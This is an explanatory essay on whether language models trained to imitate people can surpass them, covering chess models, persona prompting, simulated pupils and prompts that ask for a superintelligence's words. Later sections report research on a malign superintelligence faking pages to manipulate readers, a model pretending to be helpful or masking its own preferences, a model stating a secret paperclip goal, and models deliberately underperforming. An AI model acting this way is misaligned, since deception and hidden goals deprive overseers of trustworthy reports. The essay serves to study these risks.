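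Generalization was much harder. Suppose one expert knows that a painter was born in the town of Tarsk, and another knows which river runs through Tarsk. Neither can say which river runs through the painter's birthplace. The researchers trained a larger, billion-parameter model on single facts like these. They also gave it 80,000 two-step facts in which one expert knew both halves, to teach it what such a question looks like. Then they asked it two-step questions whose halves belonged to different experts.

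The model knew nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34 per cent of these questions correctly. Simple shortcuts, such as naming the river that the texts mention most often, would have scored 20 per cent. Rephrasing the individual facts in several ways raised the score to 37 per cent. Letting the model write out the intermediate step, the name of the town, raised it to over 60 per cent. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the problem back into selection, because once the town is written down, each half is a question that some expert could answer.

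So the model sometimes produced answers that no single source could have given, which is a modest version of what janus predicted. But it had both halves of the answer in almost every case and failed to join them about two-thirds of the time unless it could write out its steps. It improved steadily with more two-step examples, which suggests that some of the failure came from a lack of practice. The experiment doesn't show how well today's far larger models would do on the same questions.

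### From beating a crowd to beating everyone

ChessFormer 1000 outplayed the players it learned from, but the researchers had deliberately withheld millions of games by better players. Developers of ordinary language models have no such games in reserve. If their training data already includes games by the world's best players, a model must outplay those players to achieve transcendence, and there is less reason to expect the players' remaining mistakes to be random.

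Voting also needs some voters who have found the answer. In the example with scattered errors, 40 per cent of the players knew the best move, and the model only had to pick the most popular one. When nobody has solved a problem, the right answer may have no votes, and lowering the temperature can't create any. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that their own work is evidence of removing errors, not of finding solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

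Cunningham separates four standards that people tend to run together when they call a program superhuman:

- Its error is smaller than the average person's error.
- Its error is smaller than the error you get by averaging everyone's answers.
- Its error is smaller than that of the best single person.
- Its error is smaller than that of whoever does best on each particular question.

The model that learned from the lawyer and the doctor shows how much the last two can differ. It scores 78 per cent on the whole test, which is higher than either of them. But the lawyer gets 90 per cent of the legal questions right and the doctor 90 per cent of the medical ones, so someone who can consult both people would do better to take each question to the right one. The model is the better choice for someone who can consult only one of the three.

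Cunningham thinks that imitation can easily meet the first three standards by reducing noise and combining expertise. Those methods aren't enough for the fourth, but a model might meet it by filling the gaps between what different people know, noticing a pattern that people overlook, as with Venus, or using knowledge that people have but can't put into words. His best evidence for filling gaps was that GPT-3 could answer questions in Catalan fairly well, although Catalan made up only about 0.02 per cent of its training text, so it could presumably tell a Catalan speaker things that no Catalan speaker knew. Speakers of other languages knew them, though, and in 2023 he had not found a clear example of a question that a language model could answer and no human could.

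He also warns that such an example might be easy to miss. Many tests treat people's answers as the correct ones, so a model that gave better answers would lose marks. Chess avoids this problem because the rules determine who has won.

The taxonomy doesn't cover this last standard either. Abreu and colleagues say that it leaves out what they call skill discovery, and two of the experts could have answered even the paper's hardest questions by combining what they knew. A new skill, by contrast, has to be tried to see whether it works. A model that only predicts text can't do that during training, whereas reinforcement learning lets a system try an idea and keep what scores well.

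## What happens when a model is told to be an expert, a genius or a child

If a model can know where Venus will be and still repeat an astronomer's error, you may get a better answer by asking it to answer as a better astronomer. In an early story that janus passed on, a user asked GPT a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one.

The usual explanation is that GPT, before ChatGPT, matched its reply to the kind of writer the text suggested. On the internet, a question may be followed by a good answer, a bad one or a joke, and mentioning a super-smart AI in the prompt made a clever reply more likely.

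Suppose that only two sorts of writer might come next, careless ones who get the question right 30 per cent of the time and experts who get it right 90 per cent of the time. If the model thinks a careless writer 80 per cent likely and samples at a temperature of 1, it will answer correctly in

0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 42 per cent

of cases. If a different opening makes an expert 70 per cent likely, the figure rises to 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 90 = 72 per cent, although the model has learned nothing in between. No opening can take it above 90 per cent, because that is how well it plays an expert.

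The story is weak evidence for this because sampling is partly random, so the user might have got a better answer by repeating the first question.

### A chess model that rates the players

This explanation requires the model to estimate the writer's ability, and a researcher can look for that estimate if the model is small enough. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two models, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, on 16 million Lichess games. Like ChessFormer, they learned from text alone, without the rules or the players' ratings.

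Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers a model computes as it runs, to classify players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time with the larger model, but only 69.3 per cent with an untrained copy with random parameters. The difference suggests that the model had learned to estimate skill because this helped it predict moves.

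A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Karvonen also altered the estimate. He averaged the model's internal numbers over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this difference while the model played should make it continue the game as a stronger player would, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The models played 5,000 games in each condition against the lowest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300. The table gives their scores in per cent, counting a draw as half a win.

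| Model and starting position | Unaltered | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| Larger, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| Smaller, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The models with lowered skill still made legal moves more than 98 per cent of the time, so the change hadn't simply broken them.

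The games that opened with 20 random moves are the closest match to GPT's stupid answer. From the text alone, such a game looks like the work of two terrible players, and the probe classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 of these games as low-skill. The larger model scored only 16.7 per cent from these positions, but 2.6 times as much once Karvonen raised its estimate of the players' skill. That recovered about half of what it had lost compared with a normal start. The other half may remain because random moves lead to strange positions that are harder to play, or Karvonen's correction may have been too crude.

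From a normal start, raising the estimate helped much less. Karvonen suggests that the models had little room to improve, because the average rating in their training games was 1690, which was above their ability. So a model can play far below its ability if the text suggests a weak player, but it can't play far above it because the text suggests a master. In terms of Vinge's law, the limit here was the model's ability, not that of the people who played the training games.

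### Three bugs and a careless programmer

Programmers also leave clues to their ability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tests whether these clues affect the code written by Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. The researchers took 158 short programming problems with automatic tests and wrote solutions with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count, for 30 of them. They then asked Codex to solve each of the 158 problems after showing it three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples.

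Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. The examples never included the problem that Codex had to solve, so it could still have written a correct solution. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

Three bugs can say a lot about a programmer. Suppose that careless programmers leave a bug in 60 per cent of their solutions and careful ones in 10 per cent, and that both kinds are equally common. After three buggy solutions in a row, a careless programmer is

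(0.6 / 0.1)³ = 216

times as likely as a careful one. A larger model may be better at drawing this inference, and it also has more ability to hide. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains the widening gap as unwanted imitation, since buggy code is likely to come before more buggy code in the training texts. It adds that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after the buggy examples.

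The researchers thought it unlikely that the bugs had merely confused Codex, because its training code contained plenty of similar bugs. A later experiment produced a much bigger drop. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), four models had to finish a function whose first half contained a potential bug. They succeeded at the first attempt only 0.5 to 3.1 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 to 54.9 per cent when the first half was sound and 3.9 to 9.3 per cent when they were given no first half. This result is harder to interpret because the bug was in the function the models had to finish, so they needed to work around it. The paper suggests that they may have overlooked the bug or been unable to get past it, in which case they failed through lack of ability and not because they were playing a role.

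Models may also write bad code because they have memorised it. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on code where programmers tend to go wrong. GPT-4 completed 12.27 per cent of it correctly, compared with 29.85 per cent of ordinary code. Of the bugs the models produced, 44.44 per cent were identical to bugs that programmers had made. A model that seems to be writing as a careless character may therefore be repeating one real programmer's mistake from memory.

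### Toddlers, ornithologists and car mechanics

The chess and coding models had to infer how able their writer was. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, instead told ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a freely available model with 13 billion parameters, whom to impersonate. They added the words "If you were a" to the prompt, followed by an age, a profession or some other description.

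In one task, Vicuna had ten turns on a pair of slot machines and could see what each earlier turn had paid. It had to try both machines but also settle on the better one. It won less when told to be a child of 2 or 4 than when told to be 13 or 20, and ages above 20 made no further difference. It also explored more when playing younger children, just as real children explore more than adults in psychologists' experiments.

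In another task, a model described a type of car or a species of bird in 45 words. The team removed any mention of the name, and an image-recognition program tried to match the descriptions to photographs. Out of 196 types of car, ChatGPT's descriptions led to the right one about 4 per cent of the time when it played a two-year-old and 54.9 per cent of the time when it played a 20-year-old. The higher score shows that ChatGPT had the knowledge, so the two-year-old's failures came from the role. ChatGPT also did roughly twice as well when it described birds as an ornithologist and cars as a car mechanic as when the professions were swapped.

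Race and gender also changed the scores, though neither indicates whether someone can describe a car. ChatGPT described both cars and birds better as a white person than as a black person, while Vicuna described cars better as a black person. The models seem to give a character whatever ability their training texts associate with that sort of person, even when the association is a stereotype.

Salewski and colleagues also gave Vicuna a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It scored highest when playing an expert in the subject, lower as an expert in a related subject, and lowest as an expert in an unrelated one. In high-school macroeconomics, however, it scored close to random guessing as the subject expert, no better than as an expert in other subjects. They reason that if the model doesn't know how to solve the problems, it makes little difference which expert it plays.

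### Whether an expert role still helps

The exam compared roles only with each other, since even the neutral versions asked Vicuna to be a student or an average person. An average student may be a worse role than none. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) included a condition with no role. They tested nine freely available models on 27 tasks, using 21,575 questions with known answers.

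Expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. They worked best with Llama-3.1-70B, one of the largest models. When its role was fairly specific, such as an expert in ancient history, it improved on 37 per cent of the tasks and got worse on none. With very narrow roles, such as an expert on Minoan civilisation, Gemma-2-27b got worse on 22 per cent of the tasks, twice as many as it improved on. On average, specific expert roles improved results significantly, but a broad role such as "expert in history" did not.

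These effects are much smaller than the early story about GPT would suggest. One likely reason is that developers now train models to play a competent assistant, so an expert's answer is already the most likely continuation. In the example with two sorts of writer, a model that starts with a 95 per cent probability that the writer is an expert scores 87 per cent, and no role can add more than three points.

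Details irrelevant to tasks such as algebra had surprisingly large effects. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models one of twelve names or a favourite colour, and found that one such detail could lower a score by almost 30 percentage points. That figure comes from the worst detail in each set, and the worst of twelve will usually score low partly by chance. But such details also lowered scores significantly on average, so a small gain or loss from an expert role may have little to do with expertise.

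Recent work suggests that an expert role changes the style of an answer more reliably than its accuracy. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared answers to 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles. The roles consistently added depth of expertise but made the answers less clear. They were most useful for giving advice, and in medicine and psychology, whereas plain prompts did better on explanatory questions in law, finance, science and technology. The main finding of another paper is its title, *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026). Keyes could make Charlie Gordon sound like a biochemist without getting any biochemistry right, and a model with an expert role can likewise sound like an expert while giving a wrong answer, which a reader who can't check it may not notice.

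### Pupils who know too much

Vinge's law puts no limit on how stupid a character can be, and a capable model can perform badly on request, as *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* reports. But performing badly is not enough for teachers who practise on simulated pupils, or for developers who test tutoring programs on them, because they need the pupils to make the mistakes that real pupils make.

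A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column will work out 52 − 38 as 26 and 91 − 64 as 33, but will get 58 − 23 right. To play her, a model has to apply her rule exactly, even when it gives the right answer. A model that merely aims to do badly will make mistakes on sums she would get right.

Models do seem to have this problem. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes prompting models to read like people learning a second language. The prompts could lower the models' scores but didn't reliably reproduce the learners' errors. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar comparison, in which GPT-4 produced an implausible mix of bugs without guidance but could produce a realistic mix when the prompt described the common errors and how often students make them. With that prompt, the researchers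 had already supplied much of what distinguishes beginners.

Even the education levels in *Principled Personas* had little effect. Each step up, from an uneducated person through primary school to a graduate, added about 0.7 percentage points on average. Five steps would add only 3.5 points, surely far less than the gap between real people. When the models first answered without a role and then revised in character, they often matched the expected order even less well. Luz de Araujo and colleagues think the first answer limited the revision, since it is hard to play a character who doesn't know something already written down.

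*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models can't "unknow" a method they have learned, so expert habits shape their reasoning even when they play a novice. It recommends specifying which ideas and strategies a simulated pupil can use, and which misconceptions cause her errors. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models asked to reason as novices were too coherent, too wordy and too confident. It suggests that the models may have learned mostly from polished solutions, such as textbook proofs, which leave out the hesitation and wrong turns. Teachers find simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language, according to a summary in *StudentSim* (2026).

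*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examined 130 conversations between teachers and simulated primary-school pupils. Each pupil's profile set out what the child knew and which misconceptions the model had to maintain. The most common slip was to know too much. In 66.9 per cent of the slips in the subtraction lessons, the pupil used knowledge or methods the child shouldn't have had, and in another 12.4 per cent the pupil noticed or corrected one of the assigned misconceptions. All the conversations were chosen because they contained a slip, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often simulated pupils slip in general.

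They then took moments at which GPT-5.3-chat had shown more knowledge than the pupil's profile allowed and asked it the teacher's question again. The table shows the percentage of the time it broke the profile again.

| What came before the teacher's question | Subtraction | A science lesson |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 61.7 | 21.6 |
| The conversation, included in the instructions | 90.0 | 47.1 |
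| The conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3 | 37.3 |
| A new conversation, with fresh replies from the model | 70.0 | 33.3 |

The rates are high partly because the team picked questions the model had already slipped on. Still, the model slipped more often after a conversation than without one. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because it has to maintain the misconception while responding to a teacher who is trying to remove it. The slip may itself be imitation, since pupils in written lessons usually understand after this much help.

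More capable models generally slipped less, though the test may slightly favour the other models because it used GPT-5.3-chat's own failures. More reasoning didn't reliably help. In conversation, GPT-5.5 slipped slightly more often at its high reasoning setting than with reasoning switched off. The judgements are uncertain, because other language models made most of them, and human reviewers agreed with only 81 per cent of a sample of about 200.

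### What a character's failure tells you

If a model playing an eight-year-old who is supposed to make subtraction mistakes borrows a ten correctly, it spoils the lesson but shows that it can subtract. You learn almost nothing about the model from a wrong answer, because the role calls for one.

On one internet forum, a commenter applied Vinge's law to characters like her. He argued that they, like all written characters, can be at most as smart as their writer and are probably a bit less so. One reply was that the writer might be everything humans have ever written, which would not be much of a limit. Another was that an average prompt would call up an average writer, but that a large enough model should also be able to simulate someone who writes advanced physics papers. The commenter doubted this, partly because he thought there were too few great novels for a model to learn how to write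 one.

If "writer" means the model, the first half of his claim is hard to dispute. Karvonen's lowered scores and ChatGPT's two-year-old support the second half, that a character may well be less able than the model. A character's success is therefore stronger evidence of what the model can do than its failure is of what the model can't. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model can solve some problem. Suppose also that if it can, it will do so 90 per cent of the time when playing an expert and 10 per cent of the time when playing a small child, and that if it can't, neither character will ever solve it. One success by either character then shows that the model can solve the problem. A failure by the expert lowers the chance that it can from 50 to 9 per cent, but a failure by the child lowers it only to 47 per cent.

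In practice, a model can succeed without having the ability. On a question with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer from the expert raises the chance that the model has the ability only to 78 per cent. Five correct answers to separate questions would raise it to 99.8 per cent. Karvonen's 5,000 games are more convincing than one good reply to a question about a super-smart AI because they repeat the test many times.

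Luck also affects which prompt people choose. janus was almost certain of finding a prompt that made GPT-3 do any given task better after 15 minutes of tinkering, and an even better one after an hour. That may well be true, but someone who tries a hundred prompts and keeps the best may have kept one that scored highest by luck. The chosen prompt needs another test on questions that weren't used to choose it.

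A character can also recite an answer from memory, as a novelist can copy a grandmaster's game. Karvonen checked 100 of his model's games and found that by the tenth turn every one differed from all the games in its training set. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* mentions a preliminary study in which less than 0.1 per cent of the code Codex generated appeared to match the training code. That rules out most word-for-word copying, though a model could still reuse a familiar solution with the names changed.

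The prompt may also supply some of the knowledge that a character shows. If a teacher's question gives away the answer, the pupil's correct reply shows only that the model can use a hint. GPT-4 had similar help when its prompt listed the errors that students make. Karvonen's method is less open to this objection. At each layer of the model that he altered, he added the same 512 numbers whatever the position on the board. So few numbers can't contain good moves for thousands of different positions, so the model must already have been able to find them.

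The role doesn't explain every failure. As janus points out, a short prompt doesn't contain a mind. The model has to supply nearly all of the character's thinking, so a stupid character may mean that the model is weak. janus contrasts this with an imagined machine that takes a picture and opens a window onto a parallel world that matches it. If the people in that world did something foolish, you wouldn't blame the window. A character can also fail because the text is stuck in a loop, or because an unfamiliar style doesn't call up what the model knows.

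Researchers have often mistaken a bad prompt for a lack of ability. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* observes that one publication may report that models are weak at something, and then someone else shows that they are good at it when given a better prompt. But if testers can always blame the prompt for a failure, they will never conclude that a model can't do something.

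The Codex researchers counted a model as capable of a task if better prompts, a little extra training or a change to its internal numbers could get it to succeed by drawing on an ability it already had, without adding a new one. If a model keeps failing after people have seriously tried all of these, the role is no longer a good explanation. In the example above, three failures by the expert would leave only a 0.1 per cent chance that the model has the ability, if the attempts are independent. They may not be, because three prompts by the same person may all have the same flaw.

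## What a model writes when asked for the words of a superintelligence

Asking a model to play an expert can improve its answers because experts wrote some of its training text, but no superintelligence wrote any of it. Suppose someone gives a language model an unsolved problem in mathematics, followed by the heading "A solution to this problem, written by a superintelligence in 2060". A pure predictor, meaning a model trained only to continue text, would estimate what comes next on a page that begins like this rather than work out a solution. The estimate depends on who really writes such pages.

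So far, nearly everyone who has written words for a superintelligence has been a novelist, an essayist or a crank. The most likely continuation is therefore a human idea of how a superintelligence would talk, including the evasions that novelists use to avoid showing superhuman thought. For example, instead of giving a proof, the model might write that the proof is obvious in a notation invented in 2048 that human readers can't learn.

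Naming a superhuman source can work if the training text contains its real output. According to *Preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*, janus found that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like the output of Python's sort command. A plain request for a sorted list might have led the model to simulate a person sorting it badly. Python's command doesn't make such mistakes, and the internet has plenty of lists it sorted. For a superintelligence, the training text contains only imitations.

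Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example of a model falling back on such imitations. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and they wrote the start of its private reasoning, a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. This opening called for the secret thoughts of a dangerous AI, and the model supplied the best-known example by giving its goal as making paperclips. Runaway machines often have this goal in stories about AI takeover. Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, find it extremely implausible that the company's training had encouraged it.

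### What a page of correct mathematics changes

The text under the heading is also evidence about who wrote it. Suppose the model starts with a 90 per cent probability that a novelist wrote the page, 9.9 per cent for a crank and 0.1 per cent for a superintelligence. The page then opens with several new, correct lemmas, which are smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one. A novelist would manage this one time in a million and a crank one time in 100,000. A superintelligence would do it half the time, since it might begin differently.

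| Writer | Before the lemmas | Chance of such lemmas | Product | After the lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00000090 | 0.2% |
| Crank | 9.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00000099 | 0.2% |
| Superintelligence | 0.1% | 1 in 2 | 0.00050000 | 99.6% |

The product column multiplies the two columns before it, and the last column divides each product by the sum of all three products. The superintelligence starts out 900 times less likely than the novelist and ends up over 500 times more likely.

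This works only if the model can tell that the lemmas are correct. Otherwise, it can only tell that the page looks like mathematics. If a novelist would write such a page 5 per cent of the time, and a crank and a superintelligence would each do so half the time, the crank is the most likely author at 52 per cent, and the superintelligence is at only 0.5 per cent. If the model recognises every correct page and rejects 99 out of 100 false ones, the probability of a superintelligence rises to about 35 per cent, but a human author, either a novelist or a crank, is still more likely.

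The model's estimate also depends on which possible writers are on its list. Suppose that 1 per cent of such pages come from gifted human mathematicians who chose the heading as a joke, and that half of those pages also open with correct new lemmas. After reading the lemmas, the model should assign a mathematician ten times the probability of a superintelligence. Leaving the mathematician off the list would repeat Watson's mistake with the dentist.

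A model that is certain which writer it is imitating must still produce the next lemma. *R²A* (2026) calls these two steps persona selection and persona realization. Suppose that a model playing a superintelligence can write a correct next lemma 2 per cent of the time, and that it never does so in any other role. Raising the probability of that role from 0.1 to 99.6 per cent raises its success rate from 0.002 per cent to just under 2 per cent. The new lemmas improve the success rate about a thousandfold, but the model's own ability limits it to 2 per cent. By Vinge's principle, the model may be able to predict that the page will end in a complete proof without being able to write the steps.

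The model's own errors can also make a superintelligence a less likely author of the text. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) expect that models will generally find it easier to recognise genuine text than to produce it, since checking is often easier than finding. A model might therefore write a false lemma and then detect the error when reading it back. If a superintelligence makes such a mistake once in 10,000 times and a novelist or crank 99 per cent of the time, one false lemma cuts the probability that the author is a superintelligence from 99.6 to 2.6 per cent. The most likely continuation is then more work by a novelist or crank.

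### Asking for more than people can do

Hubinger and his co-authors asked how people could safely use a very capable pure predictor. They compare the procedure that collects a model's training text to a camera. The model predicts what the camera will record, so a prompt can specify what appears in the recording but not the facts behind it. For example, it can specify a page presented as a solution, but can't directly specify that the solution is correct.

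They tried this with a version of GPT-3.5 with some further training, at a sampling temperature of zero. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), the model wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution. This was a sensible prediction, because an article with that title probably wouldn't contain one. When the researchers changed the title to present the page as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety organisation, the model wrote an opening that announced a full solution and outlined what the report would cover. This was more of an attempt at the problem, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it was the model's best effort or just how such a report would begin.

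In their first draft, Hubinger and colleagues used a future date in the prompt instead of ARC's name. They removed that example after further tests convinced them that the date's effect wasn't clearly real. When asked for a text from the future, GPT-3.5 tended to write "today" and mean the present. A related model often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be inauthentic, although it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. It was inconsistent, though, and might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues weakly concluded that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. If so, putting "in 2060" in a prompt would amount to asking for a story.

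These models are now old, but the difficulty doesn't depend on their weakness. A model sees no texts from the future during training, so it may learn that every text it has to predict was written before a certain date. If it gives a text from 2060 a probability of zero, no lemmas, however brilliant, can raise that probability. Hubinger and colleagues suggest two remedies. Developers could train a model on texts in the order people wrote them, so that it always predicts later writing from earlier writing. They could also label every training text with its true date and web address, then ask for a page with a future date from a reliable site.

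To rule out fiction, a prompt could include evidence that the solution is real, such as detailed reviews and signed statements from researchers who have checked it. Even if the model then predicts a real solution, it still has to estimate who found it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a request for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would most likely have been exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly been played by a machine. As AI improves, asking for better work makes it more likely that the model will predict what another AI would write.

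That AI may be hostile. If a full solution to the alignment problem appears within a year, people may have found it, or a malign superintelligence may have written something that looks like a solution to manipulate its readers. The lemmas in the earlier example don't rule this out, because a dishonest superintelligence can also prove correct lemmas.

Suppose a model gives a 1 in 10,000 probability to a malign superintelligence already existing, and assumes that it would fake whatever page the prompt describes. If people have a 1 in a million chance of publishing a full solution this year, the superintelligence is about 100 times as likely as people to have written the page. Adding more signs that the page is genuine may not help, since the superintelligence could fake those too. It is therefore dangerous to ask for a page that people are less likely to produce than such a machine is to exist.

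By Vinge's principle, a weaker model could not reproduce exactly what the malign machine would write. Hubinger and colleagues think that its best guess could still be dangerous. They compare the model to a human researcher doing his best to act as a malign superintelligence would. His advice shouldn't be trusted, even though he is only human. The comparison seems right about trust, but it doesn't establish how much harm a poor imitation could do. A mediocre novelist, for example, may write a villain who wants to conquer the world but has a foolish plan for doing it.

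They prefer to ask only for the work of humans, ideally in a world without powerful AI. A prompt might describe a future in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, and ask for the research that people did afterwards. This makes new AI systems less likely in the imagined future, but it doesn't rule out that a malign AI already existed and faked the whole description.

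The approach also accepts a limit, which Hubinger and colleagues call "max human": any task that some group of highly capable people could complete under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, perhaps five years. They write that asking for more than this practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI. In effect, they adopt Vinge's law as a safety rule, with the best imaginable research team as the author. That limit is far above the abilities of the people who wrote the training data. They see no reason why a model trained purely to imitate particular people should exceed them, but a predictor could write the work of people who don't exist yet.

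They also advise against asking for more than the model can do. A developer could write a series of prompts that describe progressively better and less likely work, test each one, and stop when the answers no longer improve. By that standard, the heading from 2060 is a poor choice for a model that can only reach the level of a good graduate student, because it makes an AI author more likely without improving the mathematics.

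Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem with asking a model for future research. If the future is likely to contain hostile AI, a good predictor will predict what that AI writes. If not, the request is fairly safe, but there was less danger to begin with. Their restrictions are meant to avoid this problem, and whether they succeed depends partly on probabilities inside the model that nobody can yet read reliably.

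### The assistant who answers

Most people who type such a prompt today are using a model that developers have trained beyond pure prediction to play a helpful assistant. Marks and his co-authors argue that this training mainly selects and refines one of the characters the model had already learned to simulate. They call that character the Assistant, and the theory the persona selection model. They credit the idea to janus and Hubinger's paper, among others.

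On this view, when a user asks for the words of a superintelligence, the model writes a character, the Assistant, who in turn plays the superintelligence. This should improve the reply, because a helpful assistant has a reason to try to solve the problem, whereas a novelist only has to make the solution sound convincing. But the Assistant can't give the superintelligence any ability that the model lacks.

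Marks and colleagues illustrate the point with a fictional character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know the right temperature, or may have another purpose, such as sending a coded message. They think most of an assistant's strange mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word, have one of the first two causes, usually the second. The model is trying to portray a competent assistant but isn't able to. The same explanation is likely when a model writing as a superintelligence makes an elementary mistake, because the user didn't ask for an unintelligent character.

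The Assistant also appears to be a rather human character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared models' internal numbers when they played their default Assistant with those when they played other characters. In several models, the average difference closely matched the main way the characters differed from one another. According to Marks and colleagues, the Assistant lies at one extreme of this variation, close to helpful human professionals, and the same pattern exists in models before any assistant training. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, says the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that isn't human-like. If that is right, a user who asks for a superintelligence gets something like a well-read professional's impression of one.

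One reader who commented on *Claude's dark spiritual AI futurism* found some of Claude's writing about the future of AI brilliant at metaphor but terrible at reasoning and continuity, as if a bright person who had read an immense amount about AI and science fiction had written it while on drugs. This is one person's impression of part of the text, and the prompt may have invited that style.

Assistant training changes which character speaks by default, but it doesn't remove the others. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) notes that a character who rarely appears under the ordinary Assistant instructions may appear strongly when a user asks for it. A model can therefore still play the superintelligences of fiction. However, RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* says that prompting a role works surprisingly well but isn't stable, whereas training can create a stable character that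 underlies every conversation.

Stories can also change the Assistant itself. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were trained further on third-person stories about human characters, the characters' traits and behaviour could transfer to the Assistant, even though the stories contained no direct evidence about what it was like. Marks and colleagues report a similar result for stories and other descriptions of AI. Adding more accounts of badly behaved AI to a model's early training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding accounts of well-behaved AI made it behave better. So a novelist's idea of a superintelligence may influence a model even when nobody asks it to play one.

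### Whether the assistant is still a predictor

The theory is easiest to apply if a trained assistant is still a predictor that has settled on one character. Hubinger and colleagues considered this plausible but uncertain. They worried that rewarding a model for replies people like could instead turn it into an agent, a system that pursues its own goal. A model that has learned to predict people must already contain some machinery for planning, because people plan, and further training might repurpose that machinery to pursue the model's own goal. If that happened, choosing a safer character for the model to predict would offer little protection.

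Even if the model remains a predictor, its developers may not know which character they have selected. Hubinger and colleagues note that rewarding helpful replies could select either a very helpful AI or one that is pretending to be helpful. Both could earn the reward with identical replies.

Some evidence suggests that much of the predictor survives. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation formatting. The model continued the sentence as if it came from a data file for a programming notebook, instead of writing a poem. Such a file is a reasonable guess about where the line might appear.

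Another of their tests gave evidence against the view that the model is a pure predictor. In a message, a user promises to toss a coin and says the assistant will work out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice if it lands heads, or calculate how to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with heads 88 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent.

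A pure predictor should usually treat the coin as fair. Marks and colleagues made 50 versions of the test by varying the tasks and switching which side of the coin led to which task. The trained model systematically favoured the side that led to the task the Assistant preferred. Before assistant training, the same model typically gave each side about 50 per cent. Assistant training had therefore changed the model's predictions even when someone else was speaking. Marks and colleagues also cite research that found internal features specific to trained assistants, though in one study these made up less than 1 per cent of all features.

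These results rule out the view that an assistant is purely a predictor, but they leave several others open. One is that the model has preferences of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. It could then use a superintelligence's speech for purposes that neither the superintelligence nor the Assistant has. Another is that the model is more like an operating system, which runs the Assistant without wanting anything, and some of the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other characters. In that case, a bad speech comes from the characters or from the model's limited ability to portray them. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is closer to the truth, and think the answer may change as developers do more training after the first stage.

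## Models that learned by trial and checking

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a Go program built by DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. The program began with random moves and improved only by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

### A worse predictor and a better player

AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network that gives a probability for each move in a position and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program looks ahead along 1,600 lines of play, which takes about 0.4 seconds and usually finds a stronger move than the network's first guess. Training then shifts the network's guesses towards the moves the search selected, and its estimates towards the actual results of the games. The next search starts from better guesses, so it finds better moves.

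After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles.

The team also trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves in a collection of games. On test games from that collection, it rated the expert's move most likely in 60.4 per cent of positions, better than any earlier published result. It also predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did. Yet AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves, was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours.

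Suppose that in a Go position 70 per cent of professionals play a solid move and 30 per cent play a sharper one that wins more often. A program trained to predict professionals' moves should name the solid move, while one trained to win should play the sharper one, even though this makes it a worse predictor. Any player better than the professionals must sometimes choose different moves from them. Beginners do too, so the evidence for AlphaGo Zero's strength is its wins, not its differences from professional play.

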